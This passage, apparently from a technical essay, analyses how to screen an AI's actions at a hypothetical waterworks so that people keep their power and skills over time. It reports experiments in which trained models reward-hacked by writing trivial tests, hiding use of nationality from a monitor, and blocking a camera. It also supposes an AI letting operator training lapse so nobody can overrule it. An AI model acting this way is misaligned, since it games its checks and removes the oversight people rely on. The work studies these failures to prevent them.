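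The guarantee lasts because a valid plan can be extended after each action. Suppose the plans are 12 steps long and a valid one exists now. After its first action, 11 steps remain, and they end in the terminal set. Adding an action that keeps the system in that set makes a new 12-step plan, so a valid plan also exists at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every step after that. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) explains that this property, called recursive feasibility, means the system meets its limits at every future step. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may later leave safely. A full-length plan may then stop being available, which is why they need the fourth step.

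Looking ahead doesn't by itself guarantee that a safe action will always remain available, a property called recursive feasibility. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) explains that looking several steps ahead makes a dead end less likely than checking one step at a time, for example when steering around obstacles, but it leaves recursive feasibility as an open problem for its own learning-based controller. The guarantee also depends on an accurate forecast. An unexpected disturbance can push a system outside its limits, so *Predictive control barrier functions* adds a mechanism for bringing it back.

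For a screen on human power, a safe end state would be one from which people can keep their power above a fixed level indefinitely, using actions they can take themselves. The screen would keep its check on power at every step and add a second check:

$$\hat s_H(a)\in S.$$

Here $\hat s_H(a)$ is the forecast state of the town at the end of the horizon, and $S$ is the set of safe end states. From every state in $S$, people must have some action that leads to another state in $S$. The level has to be fixed, because a baseline that restarts each month would let every plan end "safely" a little lower than the last. (Fixed levels, or floors, have their own section later.)

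With this second check, a 12-month horizon is enough to stop the lapse in Case A. At month 12 the staff still have 10 bits, but there are no trainees, the last operators will leave in 12 months, and training replacements takes 18. It is already too late to prevent the drop, so the month-12 state is not in $S$ and the screen rejects the lapse at month 0.

This result depends on forecasting what happens if the AI makes no further changes. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter would check only whether a backup plan exists, and here training could lapse now and restart within six months. The filter would therefore permit the lapse and require retraining at month 6. That is reasonable for a machine, because the filter can carry out the backup plan itself. At the waterworks, a council would have to find the money and people would have to agree to be trained, so the mere possibility of restarting training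 is a weak reason to allow the lapse.

It is also harder to find a terminal set for a town than for a machine. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using regions around a stable resting state, or relying on expert knowledge of the system. A workforce has no resting state, since people retire and forget what they don't practise. A safe end state must therefore include whatever replaces lost skills. At the waterworks, the designer might require all of the following at the end of the forecast:

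- at least three people can carry out each procedure by hand
- every operator due to leave within 18 months has a replacement in training
- the training budget is outside the AI's control
- the staff have run the plant without the AI within the last three months.

A list like this covers only the ways of losing power that the designer thought of. It would miss, for example, a manufacturer ending support for the manual controls. A quiescence search that follows only captures has the same weakness. Adding the list to the screen still takes little extra work, because it involves checking conditions at month 12 instead of predicting everything that could follow.

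### Checking two dates

In the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner suggested another way to look further ahead. The post describes attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in what the AI could achieve, compared with doing nothing. Turner calculates one penalty just after the action and another at the end of a long period, assuming the AI does nothing more, and uses the larger. The later penalty captures effects that take time to develop, while the earlier one captures effects that fade before the period ends, such as a temporary improvement in the AI's own abilities.

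A screen could apply the same idea to human power with only two measurements per action. With a 36-month period, the lapse in Case A would show no loss at first and a loss of 6 bits at the end, so the action would fail the screen. But two measurements would miss a loss that begins after the first and ends before the second. If the town always began retraining as soon as its operators left, power would fall to 4 bits at month 24 and return to 10 at month 42. A check at month 48 would miss the 18 months in which the staff could barely run the plant. Measuring power at every step would catch this loss.

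The end date also has to move forward with each decision. If it stayed fixed at month 36, the screen would cover only one month of the effects of an action taken in month 35. Because Turner's method never penalises doing nothing, it would not push the AI to start retraining after a warning.

### The costs of looking further

The first drawback of looking further ahead is the added computation, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give this number as $N_A^{\,n}$ for $n$ steps with $N_A$ possible actions at each. With five possible actions each month, there are 244 million sequences for 12 months, 3.8 trillion for 18 and 60 quadrillion for 24.

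The same growth limited chess programs of the early 1970s. According to Berliner, a program that considered ten moves in every position could search only about five half-moves ahead, while one winning attack in a real game took 19. Berliner's own program used chess knowledge to consider an average of 1.5 to 3 continuations per position, and could search ten half-moves deep. With three continuations, ten half-moves produce 59,049 lines, fewer than the 100,000 that ten continuations produce in five. The program still played whole games badly because it lacked other kinds of chess knowledge.

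Forecasting one action with no further changes requires a single simulated course of events, so looking 24 months ahead takes about twice as much computation as looking 12. The number of possible sequences multiplies when the screen must also consider what the AI or the staff might do next. The screen can try a sample of them, as Chung and colleagues do when they search for actions that keep empowerment high. Sampling is fairly safe in a search for backup plans, since missing one leads only to a needless refusal. It is riskier in a search for harmful follow-up actions, because the screen would treat any it missed as harmless.

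The second drawback is that forecasting errors build up. Wabersich and Zeilinger represent the possible error as a tube that surrounds the predicted path and widens with each step. The true path stays inside the tube with a chosen probability, so their filter keeps the whole tube within the limits. This leaves less room for each later step of a plan.

For a rough calculation, suppose each month of the waterworks screen's forecast adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 bit, and these errors accumulate. An action that has no effect on power should always pass, but the errors will sometimes make it appear to reduce power by more than the 0.15-bit tolerance.

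| Horizon | Chance that a harmless action fails |
|---|---|
| 12 months | About 11% |
| 18 months | About 19% |
| 24 months | About 25% |
| 60 months | About 47% |

The same errors would let some harmful actions through. An action that actually reduced human power by 0.3 bit at month 24, but not before, would pass about 15% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true loss at month 24 was within the tolerance, the designer would have to require a forecast gain of at least 0.09 bit, and most harmless actions would then fail.

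Real errors may build up faster, because they can all be in the same direction. If the forecast assumes that operators retire at 65 but they start leaving at 60, it will be too optimistic every month. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that one common way of learning a model from data gives overconfident guarantees when the model's basic form is wrong.

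Large losses would still stand out. The 6-bit drop in Case A is about 40 times the standard deviation of the error at month 24. The designer could therefore keep the 0.15-bit tolerance for the first 12 months and allow a forecast loss of up to 1 bit from months 13 to 24. Almost no harmless action would fail the later check, though an action that cost 0.9 bit in month 20 would usually pass. (A discount factor, the subject of the next section, can make a similar trade more gradually.)

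A longer horizon also leads to needless refusals, even without random error, when the forecast leaves out ordinary maintenance. Suppose the AI proposes new pumps whose seals need replacing after 20 months. A 12-month forecast shows no problem. A 24-month forecast that assumes nobody does anything further shows the pumps failing, so the screen refuses them, although any competent operator would replace the seals. The designer can fix this by including ordinary maintenance in the forecast. But someone could argue that restarting a lapsed training programme is also ordinary maintenance, in which case Case A would pass. The further ahead the screen looks, the more its verdict depends on what the designer assumes people will do. It seems safer to count only work that already has a budget and a person responsible for it.

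### Why no general check can cover an unlimited future

Faster computers would not make it possible to check every action over an unlimited future. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves such a limit for corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction and shutdown. If attackers may have modified the AI in any way, no procedure can decide, for every such AI and every environment, whether the AI has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

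The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an AI around it. This AI does nothing while the program runs, and commits a violation if the program finishes. A procedure that could always predict whether such an AI would commit a violation could also predict whether any program would finish. Predicting this is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for all programs.

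The check becomes manageable when it covers a limited number of steps. Nayebi's procedure simulates the AI in its environment many times, for up to $H$ steps each time, and adds random noise to protect private data. It certifies the AI as safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. Nayebi shows that the time required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which is far slower than exponential growth.

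The threshold of one quarter works for an AI that violates corrigibility either in every run or in none, but an AI that violates it in a tenth of runs would usually pass. For a system that could do serious harm, a tester would want a much lower threshold and many more runs. If no noise is added, the tester would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

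A version of the same argument applies to a screen on human power. Suppose the AI proposes to install software that runs some program and closes every valve if the program finishes. No screen can correctly judge every action of this type over an unlimited future. But a screen can refuse whatever it cannot verify, so it doesn't have to judge them all correctly. Nayebi's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but it allows one that refuses every harmful action along with some harmless ones.

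The theorem also doesn't rule out a lasting guarantee for a particular system. Wabersich and Zeilinger can give one because their filter limits what the system may do and always keeps a route to a safe end state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* lists three ways around the theorem: restricting the permitted kinds of AI, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi mainly pursues the last two, arguing that developers seldom restrict what their systems can express.

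A finite certificate covers only the steps that the tester simulated. A 12-month check of Case A would find nothing wrong, however many times the tester ran it. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), like those in current safety tests of language models, and a model can produce that many in minutes. A 24-month check at the waterworks would have to simulate the town as well as the AI, and the proof assumes an accurate description of the environment.

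## Discounting later losses instead of ignoring them

A screen with a 12-month horizon gives full weight to a loss in month 12 and none to a loss in month 13. Discounting replaces this cutoff with a gradual decline in weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$, human power $k$ months from now has a weight of $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.95$, next month counts 95% as much as this month, and a month two years away counts 29% as much.

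The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying the weighted sum by $1-\gamma$ gives an average in bits, which the screen can compare with its tolerance:

$$\bar P(a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\hat P_k(a)$$

The total $1/(1-\gamma)$ is also a rough effective horizon, which is 20 months at $\gamma=0.95$ and 5 months at $\gamma=0.8$. About a third of the weight lies beyond it. Designers of reinforcement learning systems typically use the discount factor to set the planning horizon, as Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) note in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. The discount factor here applies to the months in which people hold power, whereas the one in the formula for $C_g$ applied to the time it takes to reach a goal.

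### What the training lapse costs

Suppose nobody retrains in Case A, so the staff permanently lose 6 bits from month 24. The months from 24 onwards carry a share $\gamma^{24}$ of the total weight, so the loss lowers the average by $6\gamma^{24}$ bits. At $\gamma=0.95$ that is 1.75 bits, and the screen rejects the lapse. At $\gamma=0.8$ it is 0.03 bit, and the lapse passes. The break-even $\gamma$ is about 0.857, which gives an effective horizon of only 7 months. A horizon that short is enough to catch the loss because the loss is 40 times the tolerance.

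How far a discounted screen reaches depends on the size of the loss.

| Lasting loss | Passes at $\gamma=0.95$ if it starts in | Passes at $\gamma=0.8$ if it starts in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 bit | Month 14 or later | Month 4 or later |
| 1 bit | Month 37 or later | Month 9 or later |
| 6 bits | Month 72 or later | Month 17 or later |

People also need at least 18 months' warning, because retraining takes that long. At $\gamma=0.95$, the screen gives them at least this much warning of any lasting loss above about 0.38 bit.

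Discounting also deals with the monthly bonuses that repeatedly got past the 12-month screen. At month 12 of Case A, with the drop a year away, doing nothing leads to a discounted loss of 3.24 bits. Paying the last operators to stay one more month lowers the loss only to 3.08 bits, because the bonus delays the drop only slightly. Retraining at once limits the damage to six months and lowers the loss to 0.86 bits. All three losses exceed the tolerance, but a fallback that picks the least harmful action would now start the retraining.

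The forecast still has to be long. If the staff could lose at most 10 bits, keeping the effect of the months beyond the forecast below 0.15 bit requires an 82-month forecast at $\gamma=0.95$, about four times the effective horizon. But discounting reduces the effect of errors in the later months. With the accumulating random error of 0.03 bit a month from the previous section, the discounted check would wrongly refuse a harmless action about 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for a month-by-month check over 24 months.

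Averaging also lets good months offset bad ones. Suppose an action raises the staff's power to 16 bits for two years and then leaves them with 4 bits permanently. At $\gamma=0.95$ the average rises by 2.5 bits, so the screen passes the action. Some losses pass even without a gain to offset them. Losing 3 bits for the present month only removes seven-eighths of the staff's options that month, but it lowers the average by 0.15 bit, which is just small enough to pass.

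### A score that resists trading power between months

Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a score that limits such trades. They define $P$ as the combined power of everybody at one moment, then set out axioms (conditions that any acceptable score must meet) for combining $P$ over time. The score must depend only on the values of $P$ and rise whenever one of them rises. If two courses of events offer equal power in a given month, that month must not affect which of them ranks higher. Adding the same opening months to both must not affect their ranking either. An impatience axiom requires the score to rise when power moves from a later month to an earlier one. Together, these conditions lead to a constant discount factor, $\gamma_r$, for the AI.

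A further axiom requires the ranking to stay the same if every human capability shrinks by the same factor. Heitzig and Potham list three remaining formulas, including the plain discounted sum, and choose the one that makes the AI avoid uneven power over time. Another of their axioms forces this choice, because it requires the score to stay the same when a final state in which everybody has unlimited power is added. Adding that state would make a plain sum infinite.

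After a similar step for uncertainty, the long-term score is

$$L(s)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma_r^k\,2^{-\eta P(s_k)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, $\eta$ (eta) sets the aversion to uneven power over time, and $\rho$ (rho) sets the aversion to uncertainty. If $\rho=1$, the score follows a recursive equation, which builds the value of each state from the values of the states that may come next:

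$$2^{-L(s)}=2^{-\eta P(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

The quantity $2^{-L}$ works like a running total of disempowerment. With $\eta=1$, a month at 10 bits adds 1/1,024 to it and a month at 4 bits adds 1/16, which is 64 times as much.

Heitzig and Potham assume that the process eventually ends, but the arithmetic for Case A is simpler if it never does. Treat the staff as one person and set $\eta=\rho=1$. Compared with 10 bits forever, a drop to 4 bits at month 24 multiplies the total by $1-\gamma_r^{24}+64\gamma_r^{24}$. The cost of the lapse is therefore

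$$\log_2\big(1+63\,\gamma_r^{24}\big)\ \text{bits}.$$

That is about 4.3 bits at 0.95 and 0.38 at 0.8, so the screen now rejects the lapse at both settings. Two years at 16 bits before the lapse would reduce the discounted loss at 0.95 only from 4.28 bits to 4.22. The one-month loss of 3 bits now counts as 0.43 bit and also fails the screen.

The emphasis on deep losses can also hide shallower ones. Suppose a flood leaves the staff with 0 bits this month whatever the AI does, and the AI proposes a change that would permanently take 2 bits from them starting next month. Because the flood month dominates the total, the change adds only 0.08 bit to the measured loss at $\gamma_r=0.95$, well within the tolerance. With the plain average, the added loss would be 1.9 bits. A town that used this score should leave out months that are already lost, because otherwise harmful changes would be easiest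 to approve during an emergency.

An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a version of the score that works as a screen, permitting an action only if the expected result is at least as good as keeping today's power forever. The screen has no tolerance, so it would reject the lapse in Case A at any discount factor above 0. If the discounting is steep, however, a temporary gain can still make a later permanent loss permissible. At $\gamma_r=0.8$, an extra 0.7 bit until the drop would be enough to permit the permanent loss of 6 bits. Above about 0.835, no temporary gain, however large, would be enough.

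Experiments give little guidance on the settings. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham report that a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door for a person and step out of the way in all five training runs. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\eta$ of 1.1, and did not compare other values.

### Whether delay leaves the AI's choice unchanged

According to Heitzig and Potham, delays do not affect the ratios between the probabilities of the AI's actions, and this discourages disempowerment even in the far future. Their proposed AI chooses partly at random, with the probability of each action proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term score expected after the action and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the AI favours the action with the highest score. The ratios stay the same if a delay changes every $Q$ by the same number of bits, and the recursive equation shows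 which delays do this.

Under their axioms, a delay multiplies every capability by the same factor. If slower valves made every goal at the waterworks take a month longer, whatever the AI chose, $P$ would fall by the same amount in every month of every option. Each $2^{-\eta P}$ would grow by the same factor, so the differences between the $Q$ values would not change. The claim is right for this kind of delay, but even here it is an idealisation, because Heitzig and Potham also require that some possible goal always holds already, and the capability for that goal stays at 1 however slow the valves become.

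Now suppose the delay is a wait of $k$ months before the AI's choice has any effect. Applying the recursive equation $k$ times gives, for each option $i$,

$$2^{-L_i}=S+\gamma_r^k\,X_i.$$

$S$ is the contribution from the shared months of waiting, and $X_i$ is the total from then on. A longer wait shrinks the parts that differ but not the part the options share, so the scores move closer together. The gap between them stays constant only if the options were equally good to begin with or if $S$ is zero, which would require unlimited human power during the wait.

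The same pattern holds when only one option causes a loss. Suppose the AI must choose between continuing the training and letting it lapse, and the lapse causes a loss of 6 bits starting $k$ months after the next state. The scores then differ by $\log_2(1+63\gamma_r^k)$. With $\beta_r=1$, the AI is $1+63\gamma_r^k$ times as likely to continue the training as to let it lapse.

| Delay before the loss, at $\gamma_r=0.95$ | Gap between the scores | Odds in favour of training |
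|---|---|---|
| None | 6 bits | 64 to 1 |
| 24 months | 4.3 bits | 19 to 1 |
| 72 months | 1.4 bits | 2.6 to 1 |
| 120 months | 0.18 bit | 1.13 to 1 |
| 240 months | 0.0004 bit | 1.0003 to 1 |

A larger $\beta_r$ slows the decline without stopping it. At $\beta_r=5$ the odds are 1.9 to 1 at 120 months, but practically even at 240. The score therefore gives the AI some reason to avoid a loss however late it comes, but that reason shrinks to almost nothing as the delay grows. The invariance under delays doesn't protect people from an action whose harm comes late, which is the problem in Case A.

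### Whether to discount human power at all

The impatience axiom gives later losses less weight, a practice that has long been disputed. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save and refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. Most philosophers still agree with him that a benefit isn't worth less merely because it comes later. Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, but acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the idea. The same objection applies to discounting power, because whoever runs the waterworks in 30 years will need to deal with a burst main as urgently as the present staff do.

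Ramsey worked out what would follow from discounting, and he insisted on a constant rate. If people today discounted the first fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would compare two distant dates at the gentler rate, but people alive at the earlier date would compare them at the steeper one, so successive generations would disagree about the same choice. A fixed cut-off produces this kind of conflict. When the lapse begins, it ignores a drop due at month 24, but a year later it gives the same drop full weight. A constant $\gamma$ keeps the relative weights of any two dates the same, though a fixed tolerance brings back some inconsistency. At $\gamma=0.95$, a lasting 6-bit loss 80 months away is within the tolerance, but nine months later the same loss exceeds it.

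Some of the arguments for discounting are mathematical. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an undiscounted sum over an endless future may have no finite value. Keeping 10 bits forever and keeping 4 bits forever both add up to infinity. Economists can still rank the two by comparing running totals and preferring the one that eventually stays ahead. But this method doesn't work for a screen that tolerates small losses, because any lasting loss, even a hundredth of a bit, makes the gap between the totals grow without limit, so it eventually exceeds any tolerance. The entry also reports a proof that a numerical score without discounting cannot both change smoothly and rise whenever one period gets better and none gets worse.

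Other arguments for discounting appeal to fairness and to special relationships. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that economic growth will probably make later people better off, so it is fair to ask less of the present. Derek Parfit had objected that some later people may be no better off, and that discounting would wrong them. For human power, fairness may even support giving later losses extra weight. The town needs a screen because later staff may have less power than today's, and a concern for equality would then make their losses count for more. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, considers whether a generation may favour those closest to it, much as parents favour their own children. He also discusses Parfit's objection that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms.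 Partiality also has little bearing on a loss two years away, which would fall on many of the same people.

Uncertainty is a stronger reason to discount. If there is a constant chance each month that something, such as the plant closing, will make a later loss irrelevant, multiplying by $\gamma$ correctly accounts for it. Beard and Kaczmarek add that only background risks should lower the weight of the future, while risks created by the choice itself should count against that choice. Otherwise, an AI whose plan made the plant more likely to close could use the closure as a reason to ignore the plan's effects on the staff.

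The size of the discount matters more here than the principle of discounting. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the economist Nicholas Stern discounts wellbeing by 0.1% a year, solely for the risk of human extinction. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) found strong support among philosophers (29 of them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*) for a rate of 2% a year, which most economists also favour. This 2% is a social discount rate, which economists apply to consumption and which can also reflect an expectation that later people will be richer. It is still far smaller than the discount factors in the waterworks example.

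| Discount | Time for a weight to halve | Cost of losing 6 bits for good in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | About 690 years | 5.7 bits |
| 2% a year | About 35 years | 2.2 bits |
| $\gamma=0.99$ a month | 5.7 years | 0.01 bit |
| $\gamma=0.95$ a month | 13.5 months | Practically zero |

At $\gamma=0.95$ a month, a loss counts 46% less for each year it is delayed. Extinction risk and the surveyed philosophers' rate are both far lower. A designer could defend this discount rate only by claiming that forecasts lose their value that quickly, or that people have about a 5% chance each month of noticing a problem and fixing its cause.

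The claim about forecasts is mistaken because a loss can be large even when the estimate of it is unreliable. If the forecast gives even odds of losing 6 bits in ten years, the expected loss is 3 bits, and a designer can enter that figure directly. Steep discounting may still help an AI learn from little data, and Amit and colleagues describe this benefit of lower discount factors as well known. But this benefit concerns the learning method and doesn't show that later losses matter less.

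People's ability to adapt is a better defence when the harm is visible and somebody is responsible for repairing it. It is weak in Case A, where nothing looks wrong for two years. People also need power to adapt, so losing it makes the next problem harder to fix. And if the forecast already includes the repairs people are likely to make, discounting for adaptation counts them twice. For a screen that protects human power, the safer default is therefore to keep the discount factor close to 1 and account for uncertainty in the forecast itself.

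### Scoring by the lowest point or the long-run average

A designer can avoid choosing a discount factor by scoring each action on the lowest level of power it ever leads to. The lapse in Case A then counts as a 6-bit loss whether the drop comes in two years or in two hundred. The original screen already does this within its horizon, because it requires every month to stay above a limit, which is the same as requiring the lowest month to.

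Scoring an action by the lowest point in forecast human power ignores how long that low lasts. A month at 4 bits scores the same as a century at 4 bits, so once the forecast includes one such month, an AI could make the loss permanent without changing the score. Over a very long future, some disaster will probably bring power close to zero under every option, and all actions will then score about the same. Forecast errors also distort the score more, because the month with the most pessimistic error tends to determine it.

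The long-run average gives every month equal weight over an endless future. It also counts the lapse as a 6-bit loss whenever the drop comes, and it distinguishes a permanent loss from a temporary one. But it gives no weight to a loss that eventually ends. Twenty years without control of the water supply would not lower the average if full control returned afterwards. Repairs could also always be postponed another year, because the delay would not change the average.

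The table compares the four scores with a baseline of 10 bits forever, using a discount factor of 0.95 and $\eta=\rho=1$.

| Change in the staff's power | Discounted average | Heitzig and Potham | Lowest point | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits lost for good from month 24 | 1.75 | 4.3 | 6 | 6 |
| The same loss, repaired after 18 months | 1.06 | 3.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 bits lost for the present month only | 0.15 | 0.43 | 3 | 0 |
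| 6 bits gained for 24 months, then 6 below the baseline for good | Gain of 2.5 | 4.2 | 6 | 6 |

The waterworks could sensibly keep the month-by-month limit for the first 12 months, when forecasts are fairly reliable, and add Heitzig and Potham's score for everything later. The monthly limit catches short, deep losses. It also checks each month separately, so a flood this month can't hide a lasting loss that starts next month. The long-term score catches the lapse in training. Neither stops Case B, because one more automated procedure counts as a loss of at most 0.1 bit on every score in the table.

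## Limiting how far ahead the AI itself plans

A designer can also keep the screen's horizon the same and shorten the AI's planning horizon. If the AI receives no reward for events after month 12, it has no reason to arrange a gain for month 24, or to reduce human power to get that gain. How much this helps depends on why the AI would choose a harmful action.

### Planned and accidental losses

Suppose the waterworks AI scores higher when the pumps follow its own schedule, and trained operators sometimes overrule it. If training lapses, nobody can overrule it after month 24, so an AI that counts rewards that far ahead has a reason to let training lapse. This would be a planned delayed loss, because the AI gains from the loss itself. It would be an accidental delayed loss if the AI let training lapse only to save money this month.

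Limiting the AI's planning horizon to the screen's forecast horizon removes the AI's motive to plan losses that would occur after the forecast ends. The AI can't benefit from a loss before it happens, so if its rewards stop after $M$ months, it has a reason to plan a loss with delay $D$ only when $D\le M$. As long as $M$ is no longer than the forecast horizon $H$, the forecast covers every such loss.

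Gradual losses need a stricter limit. If the AI plans 12 months ahead ($M=12$), it could plan a year of small automations that each pass the screen, because by month 12 the staff would have lost 1.2 bits and would overrule it less often. To remove this motive, the designer has to set $M=1$, so that the AI is rewarded for each decision only by its effects in the same month.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but whose planner finds the best plan over only the next $N$ steps. The agent therefore never invests in new capabilities that take more than $N$ steps to pay off. A language model has no comparable setting for how far ahead it plans, so its developers have to limit what they reward during training.

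### Training on one step at a time

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using numerical rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discusses a "myopic" version that rewards only the present step. The drawback is that users themselves have to work out which early actions deserve credit for later success and to guard against long-term harm.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made that human judgement part of the training. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action at step $i$ according to all the rewards that follow it, while MONA counts only two terms:

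$$\text{Ordinary: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots\big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\ r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer may be a person or another AI. Training works as follows:

1. The AI takes one action.
2. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see how things turn out.
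3. The training program adds this approval to the immediate reward.
4. It makes the action more or less likely according to that sum alone. Nothing the AI earns later changes the result.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but no incentive to influence later ones. The agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

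### Three experiments

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected training on the first.

In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents scored lower on the tests they had written themselves but higher on tests the researchers had held back.

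In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. Ordinary agents beat that score while almost never triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. They had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

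The third experiment is the closest to a planned Case A. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The researchers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results, ordinary training produced this cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, as well as which strategies the agent tries.

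### Counting more than one step

A designer can choose a horizon between these extremes by counting the rewards of $M$ steps and adding the overseer's approval at the end:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I_j\ +\ r^A_{i+M-1}\Big]$$

With $M=1$, this is MONA. Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons from 1 to 50 steps on the grid. Longer horizons generally made the agent more competent, until they were long enough for blocking the camera to increase its reward. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said in an interview that roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked under these conditions (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). The upper limit depends on how many steps the cheating strategy takes, which a designer of a real system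 won't know.

Unlike discounting, the cut-off at $M$ gives later rewards no weight. Under discounting, a large enough gain in month 24 can still justify waiting, but with a cut-off at 12 months that gain counts for nothing. A sharp cut-off weakens a screen, but it is useful in the AI's rewards because the designer wants distant gains to have no influence.

Even so, the cut-off doesn't completely isolate the AI from rewards beyond its horizon when $M$ is greater than 1. In month 11, an AI with a 12-month horizon will act partly for the sake of rewards in month 22. Its best action now depends on what it will do in month 11, so those later rewards can indirectly influence its current choice. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than rewarding distant outcomes directly, but they say its effects are hard to predict.

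A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues provide a counterexample, which Lindner illustrates with two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives rewards of −1, 10 and −100.

| Steps counted | Total on the first path | Total on the second path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | First |

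The agent that counts two steps does worst, so a designer can't assume that a slightly longer horizon is slightly better. Lindner advises choosing the longest step within which the AI could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. At the waterworks, a month may be too long for decisions about pumping if a few weeks of heavy pumping could ruin a well.

### What changes at the waterworks

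With $M=1$, the AI no longer has a reason to let training lapse so that nobody can overrule it two years later. But the lapse also saves money this month, and the AI is still rewarded for that saving. The same is true of replacing permanent operators with contractors on 13-month contracts, if the contractors are cheaper from the start. In both cases the gain comes soon enough for the AI to count it, while the loss falls beyond the period the screen covers. Matching the two horizons doesn't reduce the tendency, described earlier, for plans with hidden costs to score well.

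Case B also continues. Each automation saves labour in the month it is introduced, so an AI with no long-term plan would keep choosing the next one.

The overseer's approval could stop either case. Suppose letting the training lapse is worth 3 points in savings this month. An overseer who knows that retraining takes 18 months might deduct 5 points, giving the AI a reason to continue the training. An overseer who hasn't thought about retirements would deduct nothing, and the AI would let the training lapse. Case B is harder to catch because each automation looks sensible on its own. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly criticizes current training methods for mostly judging individual responses and missing effects that develop over months and years.

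Shortening the AI's horizon can even make accidental losses more likely. An AI that counted rewards over several years might continue to train operators because it would eventually need them to repair a burst main. With $M=1$, the AI loses that reason, so the training depends entirely on the overseer foreseeing the need.

### Whether long tasks need long planning

One objection is that an AI trained this way will be bad at long tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on questions that required following a chain of linked facts. When the model chose each link by how promising it looked, it often made a mistake early and rarely recovered. Forcing a correct first choice removed the difference between this method and one that looked ahead. The paper also proves that choosing by step-by-step scores can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

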